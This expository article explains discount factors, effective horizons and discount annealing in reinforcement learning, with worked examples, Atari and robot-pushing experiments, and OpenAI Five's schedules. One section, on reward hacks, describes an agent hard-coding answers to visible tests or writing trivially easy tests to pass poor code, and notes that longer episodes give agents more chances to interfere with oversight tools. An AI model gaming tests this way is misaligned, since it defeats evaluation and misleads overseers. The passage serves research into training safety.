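# Horizon curricula and discount annealing in reinforcement learning

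## The training horizon and three ways to lengthen it

A horizon curriculum is a training schedule that starts an artificial agent on rewards that arrive soon and brings in later ones as training goes on. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behavior to collect more of them. In one version, discount annealing, the trainer gradually raises the discount factor, a number that sets how much a delayed reward counts. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes its use in training OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. Another version leaves the discount factor alone and lets the agent's tasks run longer. Both address the trade-off between near and distant rewards. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement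 Learning*, lists the balance of short-term and long-term objectives among the questions that have stayed constant as the field changed.

### The basic terms in one example

Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, describe a toy problem that can illustrate all the terms needed here. An agent stands at a junction. If it turns left, it gets 10 points immediately and nothing more. If it turns right, it gets nothing for four steps and then 200 points on the fifth.

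Each position the agent can occupy is a state, each move is an action, and the points it gets after a move are the reward. A policy is the rule that picks the actions, usually by giving each one a probability, such as turning right nine times in ten. In OpenAI Five, the policy was a neural network with about 159 million parameters. In a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself, and one step may be a turn of dialogue or a request to a web server. An episode is one run, which ends when the agent reaches a terminal state (for example, a walking robot falls over) or hits a limit set by the trainer.

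The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment to the end of the episode. The value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. Without discounting, the junction has a value of 200 under the policy "always right" and 105 under a policy that chooses by coin toss.

An agent in training has to estimate these values. In temporal-difference learning, a common method, the agent takes a step, adds the reward to its current estimate for the next state, and moves its estimate for the previous state a little toward that sum. In the simplest form of the method, the first walk down the right-hand corridor changes the estimate only for the last state before the jackpot. Each further walk extends the change back by one state, so the 200 points don't affect the estimate at the junction, where the agent makes its decision, until the fifth walk.

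### The discount factor, the effective horizon and the half-life

Most algorithms do not add up rewards at face value. They multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

where G is the discounted return and R₁ the reward for the action now under consideration. At the junction, turning left is worth 10 whatever γ may be. Turning right is worth 200γ⁴, which comes to 5.12 points at γ = 0.4 and to 131.22 at γ = 0.9. The two branches break even near γ = 0.47. Below that figure the best policy goes left and above it the best policy goes right, though nothing about the corridor or the jackpot has changed.

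Raising γ does not always favor waiting for a later reward, as a companion problem from Samiei and colleagues shows. The left branch again gives a reward of 10 at once, while the right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50. The right branch's discounted return is 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between roughly 0.28 and 0.72. If a trainer raises γ from 0.2 to 0.9, the best action changes from left to right as the delayed gain gets more weight, then back to left as the loss does. An extension (one increase of the horizon within a schedule) can therefore make correct behavior wrong, and in some cases it brings back behavior that training had already abandoned.

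Two formulas convert γ into a number of steps. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is the sum of the discount weights 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals the discounted return of an agent that earns one point per step forever. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The half-life, ln(2)/(−ln γ), is the delay after which a reward has lost half its weight. It is about 6.6 steps for γ = 0.9 and about 69 for γ = 0.99.

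Rewards beyond either number of steps still count. Tang, Rowland and colleagues (2021) point out in *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* that a reward one effective horizon away still has a weight of about 1/e, or 37%. Because the weights shrink geometrically, about the same share of the total weight lies beyond the effective horizon. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a stricter measure, the number of steps needed to include all but a small share ε of the total weight. This number is the logarithm of ε to the base γ, rounded up. Setting ε to one half gives the half-life again, while setting it to 1% gives a span more than four times the effective horizon.

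| γ | Effective horizon | Half-life | Steps holding 99% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 4,603 |

Published figures are easy to misread because writers use both measures and do not always say which. OpenAI (2018), in its first announcement of OpenAI Five, described a discount of 0.998 as a half-life of 46 seconds of game time. The later paper calculates the horizon as 1/(1−γ) times the 0.133 seconds that one step lasts, which gives about 67 seconds for the same discount. For γ close to 1, the half-life is about 0.69 times the effective horizon.

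*General Discounting versus Average Reward* points out that for every effective horizon there is a task that needs a longer one, so no γ below 1 is long enough for every task. But many tasks do not need a long horizon, which matters as much in practice. Samiei and colleagues trained simple agents to collect 40 items scattered over a grid, using ten discounts with effective horizons from 2 steps to infinity. The best horizon was about 16 steps when the items lay in tight clusters and about 32 when they were more spread out. In a different task on the same kind of grid, with one large reward that vanished after a time limit, the best horizon was 128 steps. These experiments used small grids and small tables of values, so the numbers will not carry over to large neural networks, but they show that the right horizon depends on where the rewards are.

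### Discount, cutoff and episode length

A schedule can change the discount, a hard cutoff after which rewards don't count, or the length of the episode. All three settings can be called the "horizon", but they do different things.

Discounting shrinks distant rewards but never removes them. At γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.00004 of its weight, but a large enough reward can make up for any discount. At γ = 0.4, the jackpot of 200 is worth 5.12 after discounting, less than the 10 points on the left. A jackpot of 400 would be worth 10.24, slightly more than the 10 points.

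A cutoff removes distant rewards entirely. *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (De Asis, Chan and colleagues, 2019) defines a return that includes only the next h rewards. With h = 4, the jackpot adds nothing to the value of turning right, however large it is. With h = 5 and no discount, it counts in full. The method learns a separate value function for each horizon, using the value function for the horizon one step shorter. For example, the value over five steps is the next reward plus the value over four steps from wherever the agent lands. The value over zero steps is zero by definition.

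A sharp cutoff can make an agent put off a reward forever. If a prize grows by one point for every step the agent leaves it alone, an agent that always maximizes the sum of rewards over its next h steps will plan to take the prize on the last of those steps. One step later, the window has moved forward by one step, so the agent again plans to wait until the end, and it never takes the prize. An agent with γ = 0.9 stops waiting when the prize reaches 9 or 10 points, and its plan does not change as time passes. According to *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, a discount that moves forward with the agent gives consistent policies only if it is geometric, which a cutoff is not.

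Changing the length of the episode changes what the agent experiences. For language-model agents, this usually means a turn cap, which limits the number of interactions with the environment in one episode. With a cap of four on the junction problem, every episode ends before the jackpot. A cutoff of four also prevents the 200 points from affecting the choice at the junction, but an agent trained with the cutoff can still wander down the corridor while exploring. It will occasionally collect the jackpot and will learn correct values for the states near the end of the corridor, because the jackpot is within the cutoff from there. The capped agent has never seen the jackpot, and when the trainer lifts the cap, the agent enters states it never encountered in training.

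In the task with the vanishing reward, Samiei and colleagues limited each episode to 6,250 steps. Their agents learned to fetch the large reward in every run but were less reliable at picking up the small ones afterward. The researchers suspect that the limit left too little time for the small rewards, but they did not test this with longer episodes.

Episode length often differs greatly from the effective horizon implied by the discount. Tang and colleagues note that in simulated robot control, the usual discount is 0.99 and episodes run for 1,000 steps, which is ten times the effective horizon. In such a case, raising the cap on episode length shows the agent new states but doesn't make its decisions more far-sighted, while raising γ makes its decisions more far-sighted in states it already knows.

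### What a short-sighted training process can still produce

The optimization horizon is how far in the future a reward can be and still influence the training of a present action, whether a discount or a cutoff sets the limit. It describes the training process and does not measure how long a plan the finished policy can carry out.

The best item-collecting agents weighed rewards over only 16 or 32 steps but still cleared a grid of 40 items, which takes much longer, because they moved from each nearby item to the next. The shortest optimization horizon is one step, which is the same as γ = 0. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) observe in *MONA* that a policy trained this way can still behave coherently over many steps, just as language models learn to predict one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time yet write coherent paragraphs. A trainer can also supply foresight deliberately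 by having an overseer reward each step for how useful it looks, which is the idea behind MONA, the training method the paper is named after.

This is a serious qualification for language-model agents, which start reinforcement learning already able to follow plans of many steps, an ability learned from text. A short optimization horizon does not remove that ability. It only means that training does not reinforce an early step for setting up a later reward, and Farquhar and colleagues claim no more than this for their own method.

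### Reward hacks, and what an extension puts at risk

Whether that is good depends on the reward. A reward hack is behavior that earns high reward in a way the designer would reject if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues divide reward hacks into two kinds, and the division corresponds closely to the optimization horizon.

In a single-step hack, one undesired action is enough to earn the high reward. Suppose an agent has to write a program and is rewarded for passing tests it can see. It could write code that recognizes each test input and prints the expected answer without solving the problem. This takes no foresight, so training with a one-step horizon can teach it as well as training with a longer one.

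A multi-step hack needs at least two steps, none of which is enough on its own. Suppose an agent writes the tests first and the program second, and the reward for the tests depends on whether they are correct but not on how much of the problem they cover. The hack is to write tests that are correct but trivially easy, then a poor program that passes them. The easy tests earn no extra reward on the first step, and the poor program would fail thorough tests on the second, so the agent gains only by combining the two. If the optimization horizon is one step, training gives the agent no incentive to prefer easy tests to thorough ones. If it is two steps, the reward for passing is also credited to the earlier choice of tests, so easy tests become the better choice.

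Longer episodes also make the agent harder to oversee. They give it more decisions to make, more chances to interfere with the tools people use to check it, and more ways to reach states that people do not know well.

Before lengthening the horizon, a trainer therefore has two questions to answer. The first is whether the policy and value function learned under the short horizon are a good start for the longer one. They may not be if the best action has changed, as at the junction, and the old estimates favor the wrong one. A rising score on the real task is fair evidence that what was learned carries over. For example, OpenAI Five won more games after its trainers resumed training at longer horizons.

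The other question is whether the good conduct carries over when the horizon is extended. A rising score does not show that it does, because a successful hack also raises the score. An agent that wrote thorough tests under a one-step horizon may have done so out of a habit firm enough to last, or only because easy tests had never earned it anything. Its behavior before the extension would look the same in either case.

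## Why training starts with a short horizon

When the rewards that matter arrive late, starting with a short horizon instead of a long one makes sense only if it speeds up or steadies early learning enough to outweigh the relearning needed later. There are good theoretical reasons to expect this at the beginning of training, when the agent has poor estimates and little experience. Experimental results are more mixed, and in some runs starting with a short horizon left the agent stuck with a poor strategy.

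### How errors build up in value estimates

Temporal-difference learning bootstraps, meaning that it moves each estimate toward a target that includes γ times the agent's own estimate for the next state. At the start of training, a neural network's estimates are close to arbitrary, and γ determines how much they affect each target. At γ = 0 they have no effect, because the target is just the reward the agent received.

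Errors accumulate more when the discount factor γ is higher. Suppose each update adds an error of 0.1 to the discounted error from the next state. The total error e settles where e = 0.1 + γe, so e = 0.1/(1−γ), which is 1 at γ = 0.9 and 10 at γ = 0.99. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) prove a general version in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. If an agent's model of its environment is wrong about a single step, its estimates of long-run value can be wrong by up to 1/(1−γ) times as much.

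Q-learning, a widely used method, tends to turn random errors into overestimates. It estimates a value for each action in each state, called a Q-value, and its target uses the highest Q-value in the next state. If two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate is wrong by +1 or −1 at random, the higher estimate is +1 three times out of four, so it averages 0.5 instead of 0. If this happens in every state, the excess passes back from step to step and settles at 0.5γ/(1−γ), which is 4.5 at γ = 0.9 and 49.5 at γ = 0.99.

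Neural networks worsen the problem because an update for one state also changes the estimates for similar states, often including the next one. If raising the estimate for a state by 1 point also raises the estimate for the next state by 1.05, the target rises by 1.05γ, which is 0.945 points at γ = 0.9 and about 1.04 at γ = 0.99. The estimate therefore catches up with its target at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.99 each update widens the gap, and the values grow without limit if training keeps repeating that update.

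*Optimizing the Long-Term Behaviour of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pushing and Grasping* (Chau, 2022) reports this kind of divergence. The thesis adapts a system for pushing and grasping to a pushing-only task, in which a simulated robot sorts three cubes and three cuboids into separate regions of a table. After 40,000 training steps at γ = 0.99, the network predicted values between 50 and 55, far above the true values, and only 19% of the robot's pushes changed anything on the table. At γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.8, the estimates were also too high but did not diverge, and over two thirds of the pushes changed something. None of these agents could do the whole task, partly because the network's design restricted it to a coarse grid of possible pushes.

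Target networks and Double Q-learning can control the errors without shortening the horizon. A target network is a copy of the value network that stays fixed for a while and supplies the targets, so the targets don't change with every update. Double Q-learning chooses the best next action with the current network but takes that action's value from the copy, which makes it less likely that a single overestimate determines both the choice and the value. After Chau switched to a better network, the values at γ = 0.99 still diverged without a target network, and also with a target network but no Double Q-learning. With both, the robot learned the task.

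### Distant rewards add noise

An agent can rely less on its own estimates by waiting for the actual rewards, but then it has to average out their randomness. Suppose every reward has an independent random part with a variance of 1. Over a long episode the discounted return has a variance of

1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1−γ²),

which is about 5.3 at γ = 0.9 and about 50 at γ = 0.99. To estimate the average return equally well at the higher discount, the agent needs nearly ten times as many episodes. Real rewards are seldom independent, so the exact ratio varies from task to task.

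How much a short horizon helps depends on how long an action's effects last. If turning left rather than right changes only the next three rewards, the hundreds of rewards after them carry no information about the turn, and a high discount factor adds them to the agent's evaluation of it as noise. If the turn determines a reward 200 steps later, an agent with γ = 0.9 gets almost no signal from that reward, and reducing noise will not help. Noise from long horizons also affects language-model agents, and their training can collapse if it begins with long episodes.

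### Overfitting with too little experience

Jiang and colleagues prove theorems about an agent that knows the rewards but has to learn from experience how its actions change the state. The agent tries every action n times in every state, estimates the transition probabilities from the results, and computes the best policy for the estimated model. It plans with a discount γ, and the researchers evaluate its policy in the real environment with a discount γₑ that is at least as high. Planning with γₑ would always be best if the model were perfect, but when the model has errors, a lower γ can produce a policy that does better even when evaluated with γₑ.

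The explanation is overfitting. In ordinary statistics, a very flexible curve fitted to a handful of points captures the accidents of the sample along with the trend. Here the flexibility is the number of candidate policies, meaning those that would be best under at least one possible set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0, if no two actions tie, the only candidate is "take the highest immediate reward". When γ is close enough to 1 and the states don't all offer the same top reward, there are at least A^(S−2) candidates, where A is the number of actions and S the number of states. With 10 states and 2 actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

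Between these extremes, raising γ can add candidates but never removes one. Jiang and colleagues prove this by slowing the environment down, so that ten times out of eleven the agent stays where it is instead of moving on. All policies then rank in the same order at γ = 0.99 as they did in the original environment at γ = 0.9, so a policy that was best in the original is also best in the slowed version. The best policy in any single environment can still change as γ rises, as it does at the junction. Having more candidates increases the chance that one looks best only because of flukes in the data.

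Jiang and colleagues turn the trade-off into a bound on the value lost:

loss ≤ R(γₑ − γ)/((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + 2R/(1 − γ)² × √(ln(2SAN/δ)/(2n))

R is the highest possible reward, N is the number of candidate policies at γ, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The first term bounds the loss from planning with a shorter horizon. It equals R times the difference between the two effective horizons, so planning at 0.9 for a task evaluated at 0.99 loses at most (100 − 10)R = 90R this way. The second term bounds the loss from planning with an inaccurate model. It scales with the square of the effective horizon (100 at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99) and also increases with N. More data shrinks only the second term, and halving it takes four times as many samples. The discount that minimizes the bound therefore rises as data accumulates.

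The formula explains the direction of the effect, but it is too loose to use for choosing a discount. For 10 states, 2 actions, rewards of at most 1, 20 samples per action in each state and δ = 0.05, it allows a loss of more than 170 at γ = 0.9, although no policy can lose more than 100. Experiments are needed to find the size of the effect.

Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions and evaluated every policy at γₑ = 0.99. For each problem, they drew 1,000 data sets at each size, ranging from 5 to 50 sequences of ten random actions. The best planning discount rose with the amount of data in almost all problems, but its average stayed below 0.65 even with the largest data sets. They found the same pattern in RockSample, a standard planning benchmark, where the agent has an accurate simulator but can run it only a limited number of times before each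 move. An intermediate planning depth always gave the most reward, and the best depth increased as the number of simulated runs rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

The averages are low partly because of the problems themselves. In these random environments, each action leads at random to one of five states, so the effect of a choice fades within a few steps and a long horizon adds little. A discount of 0.65 would hurt performance much more in a maze or a strategy game.

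No fixed discount was best at every data size. This is the strongest theoretical argument for a schedule, because an agent has little data early in training and more later. But Jiang and colleagues did not train any agent on a schedule, and their data came from random actions, so the discount could not affect which data they collected. In ordinary training, the current policy collects the next batch of experience, and a shortsighted policy may never reach the states where planning further ahead would bring more reward.

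### The Atari experiment of 2015

Four years before OpenAI Five's victory, François-Lavet, Fonteneau and Ernst (2015), in *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a discount schedule on the deep Q-network, an agent that applies Q-learning to Atari games and sees only the pixels on the screen. They compared the idea to the way small children gradually learn to wait for a larger treat. Every 250,000 steps they updated the discount by the rule

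γₖ₊₁ = 1 − 0.98(1 − γₖ)

Each update shrinks the gap between γ and 1 by 2%, which lengthens the effective horizon by about 2%. After 20 million steps, γ reached 0.99, the usual constant value for this agent. The paper does not give the starting value, but calculating back 80 updates from 0.99 gives about 0.95, so the effective horizon grew from about 20 steps to 100.

François-Lavet and colleagues ran each setting five times with different random seeds and compared it with a constant discount of 0.99. They regularly paused training to test the agent for 125,000 steps, and scored each run by its best test average. The scores below are averages over the five runs, with the lowest and highest run in brackets.

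| Game, after 20 million steps | Constant γ = 0.99 | Rising γ |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 4,072 (2,941–4,774) | 6,095 (2,570–11,717) |
| Q-bert | 7,960 (7,527–8,262) | 13,031 (12,828–13,351) |
| Breakout | 363 (346–374) | 356 (351–362) |
| Enduro | 846 (777–950) | 996 (929–1,099) |
| Beam rider | 8,699 (8,379–9,201) | 9,741 (9,011–10,389) |

On Q-bert, the worst run with a rising discount factor beat the best run with a constant one by more than 50%, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Enduro and Beam Rider show smaller gains, with some overlap between the two sets of runs, and Breakout shows no gain. François-Lavet and colleagues attribute the faster learning to greater stability at low discount factors.

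The comparison cannot separate the benefit of raising the discount from the benefit of a lower discount. The agents on the schedule spent almost all of the 20 million steps below 0.99, and no third group trained with a constant lower discount, such as 0.97. If such a group had matched the schedule, that would have meant 0.99 was too high for these games at this stage of training.

A longer experiment of 50 million steps added the game Space Invaders and a third setting in which the learning rate also changed. The learning rate, which determines how much each update changes the network's weights, started at twice the usual value and fell by 2% every 250,000 steps, so it was inversely proportional to the effective horizon until γ reached 0.99. In both settings where γ rose, it stayed at 0.99 after reaching that value.

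| Game, after 50 million steps | Constant γ and learning rate | Rising γ only | Rising γ, falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 6,150 | 6,016 | 16,124 |
| Q-bert | 12,958 | 13,997 | 14,996 |
| Breakout | 401 | 389 | 423 |
| Enduro | 817 | 929 | 1,129 |
| Beam rider | 9,606 | 10,677 | 12,473 |
| Space Invaders | 1,976 | 1,954 | 2,750 |

By this point the schedule alone had lost most of its advantage. In Q-bert its lead had shrunk from 64% to 8%, because the agent with the constant discount had nearly reached the score that the agent with the schedule had at 20 million steps. In Seaquest, Breakout and Space Invaders, the schedule alone did slightly worse than no schedule. On this evidence, starting with a short horizon mainly saved time and did little for the final score.

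Adding the falling learning rate gave the best score in all six games. The experiment has no runs with a constant discount and a falling learning rate, so the learning rate alone may explain most of the improvement. The table also gives only one number per setting, with no measure of spread. Two of its Enduro scores, 817 and 929, are identical to those of the first runs in the earlier experiment, which suggests that the figures come from single runs. A single run is weak evidence in a game whose scores vary as much as Seaquest's.

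François-Lavet and colleagues also let the discount factor rise past 0.99 in Q-bert and Seaquest. Scores fell sharply, while the network's value estimates climbed far above any return the agent could obtain. Raising the discount factor gradually therefore did not keep the agent stable at every horizon. If the rule had continued to 50 million training steps, γ would have reached about 0.9991, giving an effective horizon of over 1,100 steps, eleven times the horizon at which the agent was stable.

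### What a short start can cost

In Seaquest, a submarine game, two of the five runs with a rising discount scored above 11,000, more than twice the best run with a constant discount. The other three scored between 2,570 and 2,583, below the worst run with a constant discount. The rising discount raised the average score by half but lowered the median from 4,280 to 2,583, so a single run would more likely than not have done worse with it.

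The three scores are so close that the agents had probably settled on the same mediocre strategy. François-Lavet and colleagues describe this as a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, and they argue that a low discount factor makes it more likely by reducing exploration. Their agent explored by occasionally taking a random action. Suppose a better strategy requires ten unrewarding moves in a row. A random action may start the agent down that path, but if the agent places little value on the reward at the end, its next deliberate move will take it back. It therefore gets little experience of the path and still has no good estimate of the path's value when γ rises.

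The errors that a low discount factor suppresses can be useful, because overestimating an unfamiliar action gives the agent a reason to try it. In another Seaquest run, François-Lavet and colleagues increased the share of random actions until the agent escaped from the local optimum. This result covers only one game, but it suggests that a trainer who shortens the horizon should monitor exploration as well as the score.

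### A schedule that made no difference

In the second part of the pushing study, Chau tested a schedule that raised γ from 0 to its final value over the first 10,000 of 40,000 steps, so the robot at first learned only from immediate rewards. Chau wanted to keep the network's arbitrary initial estimates out of the targets until the network had learned something about rewards. By this stage, the system used both a target network and Double Q-learning.

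The task clearly required a long horizon. The best agent that stayed at γ = 0 completed 32.5% of the test scenes, while the two best agents with a final discount of 0.99 completed 95%. Of these two, the agent trained with the schedule needed 25.2 pushes per completed scene and the one trained without it needed 22.9, though they also differed in how they explored. Across all pairs of agents that differed only in the schedule, Chau found no clear advantage to training with or without it. Each configuration had only one training run, so Chau could have missed a modest effect.

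Double Q-learning may explain why Chau's result differs from the one for Q-bert. The Atari agents of 2015 had a target network but no Double Q-learning, and their main problem at high discounts was overestimation. If starting with a short horizon helps mainly by limiting overestimation, it helps less when Double Q-learning already does so. The two studies differ in too many other ways to settle this, but a trainer can easily test it by running Double Q-learning with and without the schedule.

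### When a low discount helps

Recent experiments with constant discounts help identify which tasks are likely to benefit from a short horizon, though they do not test whether lengthening it later works. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) studies the Blackwell discount factor, the threshold above which the best policy stops changing, for agents that cannot see the full state of their environment. At the junction this threshold is about 0.47, and a higher γ can only add difficulty. Lefebvre and Durand also took 10,000 random problems with ten states and merged states so that the agent could no longer tell them apart. The threshold tended to fall as the agent could distinguish fewer states. An agent that cannot distinguish any states has to act the same way in all of them, so it gains nothing from planning ahead.

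They also trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that adjusts the probabilities of actions in small steps. With accurate sensors, the highest discount they tried, 0.98, worked best. With moderate sensor noise, a shorter horizon could do better, and with heavy noise the agents failed at every discount.

Noise had the opposite effect when Trukhan, Mazhnik and Oganov trained agents to shift the atoms of an aluminum-iron crystal until the forces between them almost vanished (*Acceleration of Crystal Structure Relaxation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). To encourage exploration, they added noise to the forces the agents saw. With little noise, agents trained at γ = 0.9 needed 11 steps on average and agents trained at γ = 0.9999 needed 14.5. With strong, constant noise, the γ = 0.9 agents needed 30 steps and the γ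 = 0.9999 agents needed 20.4.

Trukhan and colleagues suggest that strong noise makes the immediate reward misleading, so an agent does better to weigh it against a longer run of later rewards. They did not test this explanation, and with five seeds per setting the spreads overlap (30 ± 9 against 20.4 ± 10.1). Still, the pattern partly recurred with a second algorithm, which did best with the lowest discount and the least exploration. These results are a reason not to treat the variance argument, that more noise calls for a shorter horizon, as a general rule. The best horizon depends on whether the noise hides the state from the agent or makes the next reward a poor guide to the action.

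A short horizon can also be the wrong choice from the start. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, trained agents to adjust a setting of an evolutionary search algorithm while it ran. A good run took about 67 steps on their smallest problems and about 150 on the next size up, which exceeds the effective horizon of 100 steps at γ = 0.99. With Double Q-learning and the original reward, the best policy for the largest problems had a running time of 8.6 per unit of problem size at γ = 0.99 and 6.0 without discounting, compared with 6.3 for a policy derived from mathematical theory. PPO was not similarly successful, and the paper reports that its variance became a fundamental problem without discounting.

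Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a higher discount covers long episodes better but makes learning less stable. Their results support the claim about stability only when they subtracted an amount from the reward at every step to make the agent explore more. With that modified reward, γ = 0.99 gave the best policies and the fastest learning. Without a discount, learning was slower and the policies were worse. With the original reward, the agent also learned faster with higher discounts on the largest problems. On the same task, the agent thus needed a long horizon when it explored too little and did better with a shorter one once the reward encouraged it to explore.

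## How to anneal the discount: OpenAI Five and Rerun

OpenAI Five had to connect actions with results over much longer delays than the Atari agents did. A game of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes, and the agent chose an action every fourth frame at 30 frames per second, which makes roughly 20,000 steps per game. OpenAI trained the agent using PPO with a very high discount factor, which it raised during training. Researchers, including those at OpenAI, had generally believed that such long tasks would need new methods such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which an agent chooses among ready-made routines of many actions.

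OpenAI Five could start with a much shorter horizon than a whole game because most rewards came quickly. An agent that looked only a minute ahead still had plenty to learn from. According to Berner and colleagues, winning earned 5 points, but the agent also gained 2.25 for destroying an outer tower and 0.006 for each unit of gold, and lost 1 when its hero died.

### Two accounts of the schedule

In June 2018, OpenAI reported that it had raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during its latest training run, which lengthened the half-life from 46 seconds to five minutes. The longest half-life in the paper that introduced PPO was half a second. In their later account of the whole project, Berner and colleagues report that the horizon grew from 60 to 840 seconds.

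The figures differ partly because the first pair are half-lives and the second pair are effective horizons in game time, H = T/(1 − γ), with T = 0.133 seconds per step. The table makes all the figures comparable and includes Rerun, a second agent that OpenAI trained from scratch in 2019.

| Training run | γ | Effective horizon in steps | Effective horizon in seconds | Half-life in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
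| Run reported in June 2018, start | 0.998 | 500 | 67 | 46 |
| Run reported in June 2018, end | 0.9997 | 3,333 | 444 | 308 |
| Final OpenAI Five, start | 0.99778 | 450 | 60 | 42 |
| Final OpenAI Five, end | 0.99984 | 6,300 | 840 | 582 |
| Rerun, start | 0.99926 | 1,350 | 180 | 125 |
| Rerun, end | 0.99963 | 2,700 | 360 | 249 |

The remaining difference comes from the two accounts covering different runs. The June announcement described the system as of June 6, 2018. In August, OpenAI (2018) said it usually trained each major revision from scratch, but the current version contained parameters that had been training since June 9. Berner and colleagues date the start of the final run to June 30. Whichever date is used, the run that produced the agent that beat the champions in April 2019 began after the June 6 snapshot.

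Over the final run, the weight of a reward ten minutes away rose from about 0.005% to 49%. Even at the end of the run, the effective horizon was less than a third of the length of a typical game.

### When the trainers changed the horizon

During the ten-month run, Berner and colleagues changed settings when the agent's skill plateaued, rather than on a fixed timetable. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating computed from game results. A random player scores 0, and a lead of about 8.3 points means winning roughly 80% of games. The run was too expensive to test each change separately, so they tried changes on the main run, kept the ones that worked and reversed others.

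A plateau can have causes other than too short a horizon, such as too high a learning rate or too little exploration. In August 2018, the team repeatedly changed the learning rate in the last days before The International, the game's main tournament, where OpenAI Five lost both its games. The researchers concluded that human intuition, especially under time pressure, was not the best way to choose such settings.

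For Rerun, which trained from May to July 2019, they turned what they had learned into a planned schedule with four changes:

| Day | TrueSkill | Change begun |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 210 | Team spirit from 0.3 to 0.8 |
| 20 | 232 | Horizon from 180 to 360 seconds |
| 33 | 245 | Exploration bonus from 0.01 to 0.001 |
| 42 | 258 | Learning rate from 0.00005 to 0.000005 |

Team spirit is the share of each hero's reward that comes from the team's average rather than from the hero's own results. The exploration bonus rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied. The trainers phased in each change over one to two days, a period that covered several thousand versions of the network.

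The team also planned to extend the horizon to 840 seconds, but Rerun matched OpenAI Five before reaching that stage. They stopped training when Rerun was winning more than 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five. By then, Rerun had used about a fifth as much computing power as OpenAI Five.

Berner and colleagues list the horizon increase from 360 to 840 seconds among the changes that were "ultimately not important", but they also expected Rerun to improve further, partly because its horizon had not reached the final setting. These views are compatible, because Rerun shows that an agent can match OpenAI Five without the longest horizon but leaves open whether the longest horizon would have made it stronger.

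The schedule also cannot show how much the extension to 360 seconds contributed. Rerun gained 22 points in the week before the extension began and 13 in the 13 days after, but progress usually slows as an agent improves. A fair comparison would require a copy of Rerun that stayed at 180 seconds.

Anyone who copies this schedule has to choose whether to raise γ or the horizon linearly, because the results differ greatly. If γ rises linearly from its value at a 60-second horizon to its value at an 840-second horizon, the horizon is only 112 seconds halfway through the schedule and about 365 seconds after 90% of it, so it more than doubles in the last tenth. Berner and colleagues describe their transitions as usually linear and give this setting in seconds, which suggests that they raised the horizon linearly and calculated γ from it.

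### What happens to the value function

Raising γ changes the quantity that the value function has to predict. Suppose one team keeps earning one point per step more than its opponents. If the game went on forever, this lead would be worth 450 points at a horizon of 60 seconds and 6,300 at 840 seconds, or 14 times as much. An estimate learned at the shorter horizon would therefore be far too low at the longer one.

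Multiplying every estimate by 14 would not fix this, because the right factor depends on how much of the game is left. For the same steady lead, the factor is about 13 with 45 minutes left, 7 with ten minutes left and 1.5 with one minute left. The value of a single reward on the next step does not change. The network therefore has to relearn its estimates state by state.

Tang and colleagues derive an exact relation between the value functions for a lower discount γ and a higher discount γ′, with the policy held fixed:

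V(γ′) = V(γ) + D·V(γ) + D²·V(γ) + …

The operation D treats the values it is given as rewards, starting with the next state. It adds them up using the old discount and multiplies the sum by γ′ − γ. Applying D repeatedly gives a series of corrections to the old value function.

For a steady reward, each correction is c times the one before, where

c = (γ′ − γ)/(1 − γ) = 1 − H/H′

and H and H′ are the old and new horizons. When the horizon doubles from 180 to 360 seconds, c is one half. A lead of one point per step starts with an estimate of 1,350, and the corrections add 675, 337.5, 168.75 and so on until the total reaches 2,700. Three corrections bring the estimate to 94% of its new value. If the horizon jumps from 60 to 840 seconds, c is 13/14, and three corrections bring the estimate to only 26% of its new value.

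OpenAI Five relearned its values from new games rather than computing this series, and the number of corrections does not translate into days of training. The calculation still shows why the value function can adjust more easily to several modest extensions than to one large one, since it can largely catch up after each.

Tang and colleagues also warn that simply raising the discount rarely works well. In simulated robot control, for example, an effective horizon as long as the episodes would require a γ of at least 0.999. They suggest that the estimates may become too noisy, or the differences between actions too small relative to the values. In the Dota example, an action that earns one extra point changes the estimate by one part in 450 at the short horizon and one part in 6,300 at the long one. A network accurate to within 0.1% could detect the first difference but not the second. OpenAI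 Five reduced the noise by using very large batches of one to three million steps per update.

### How PPO credits actions for distant rewards

PPO makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive, meaning that it turned out better than the value function predicted. OpenAI Five calculated advantages by generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which starts from the prediction error at each step:

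δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here rₜ is the reward for the action, sₜ is the state before it and sₜ₊₁ the state after it. GAE then adds up the errors that follow the action, giving less weight to later ones:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The setting λ ranges from 0 to 1. At 1, the agent uses all the rewards that follow, with all their noise, while at 0 it uses only one reward and relies on the value function for the rest.

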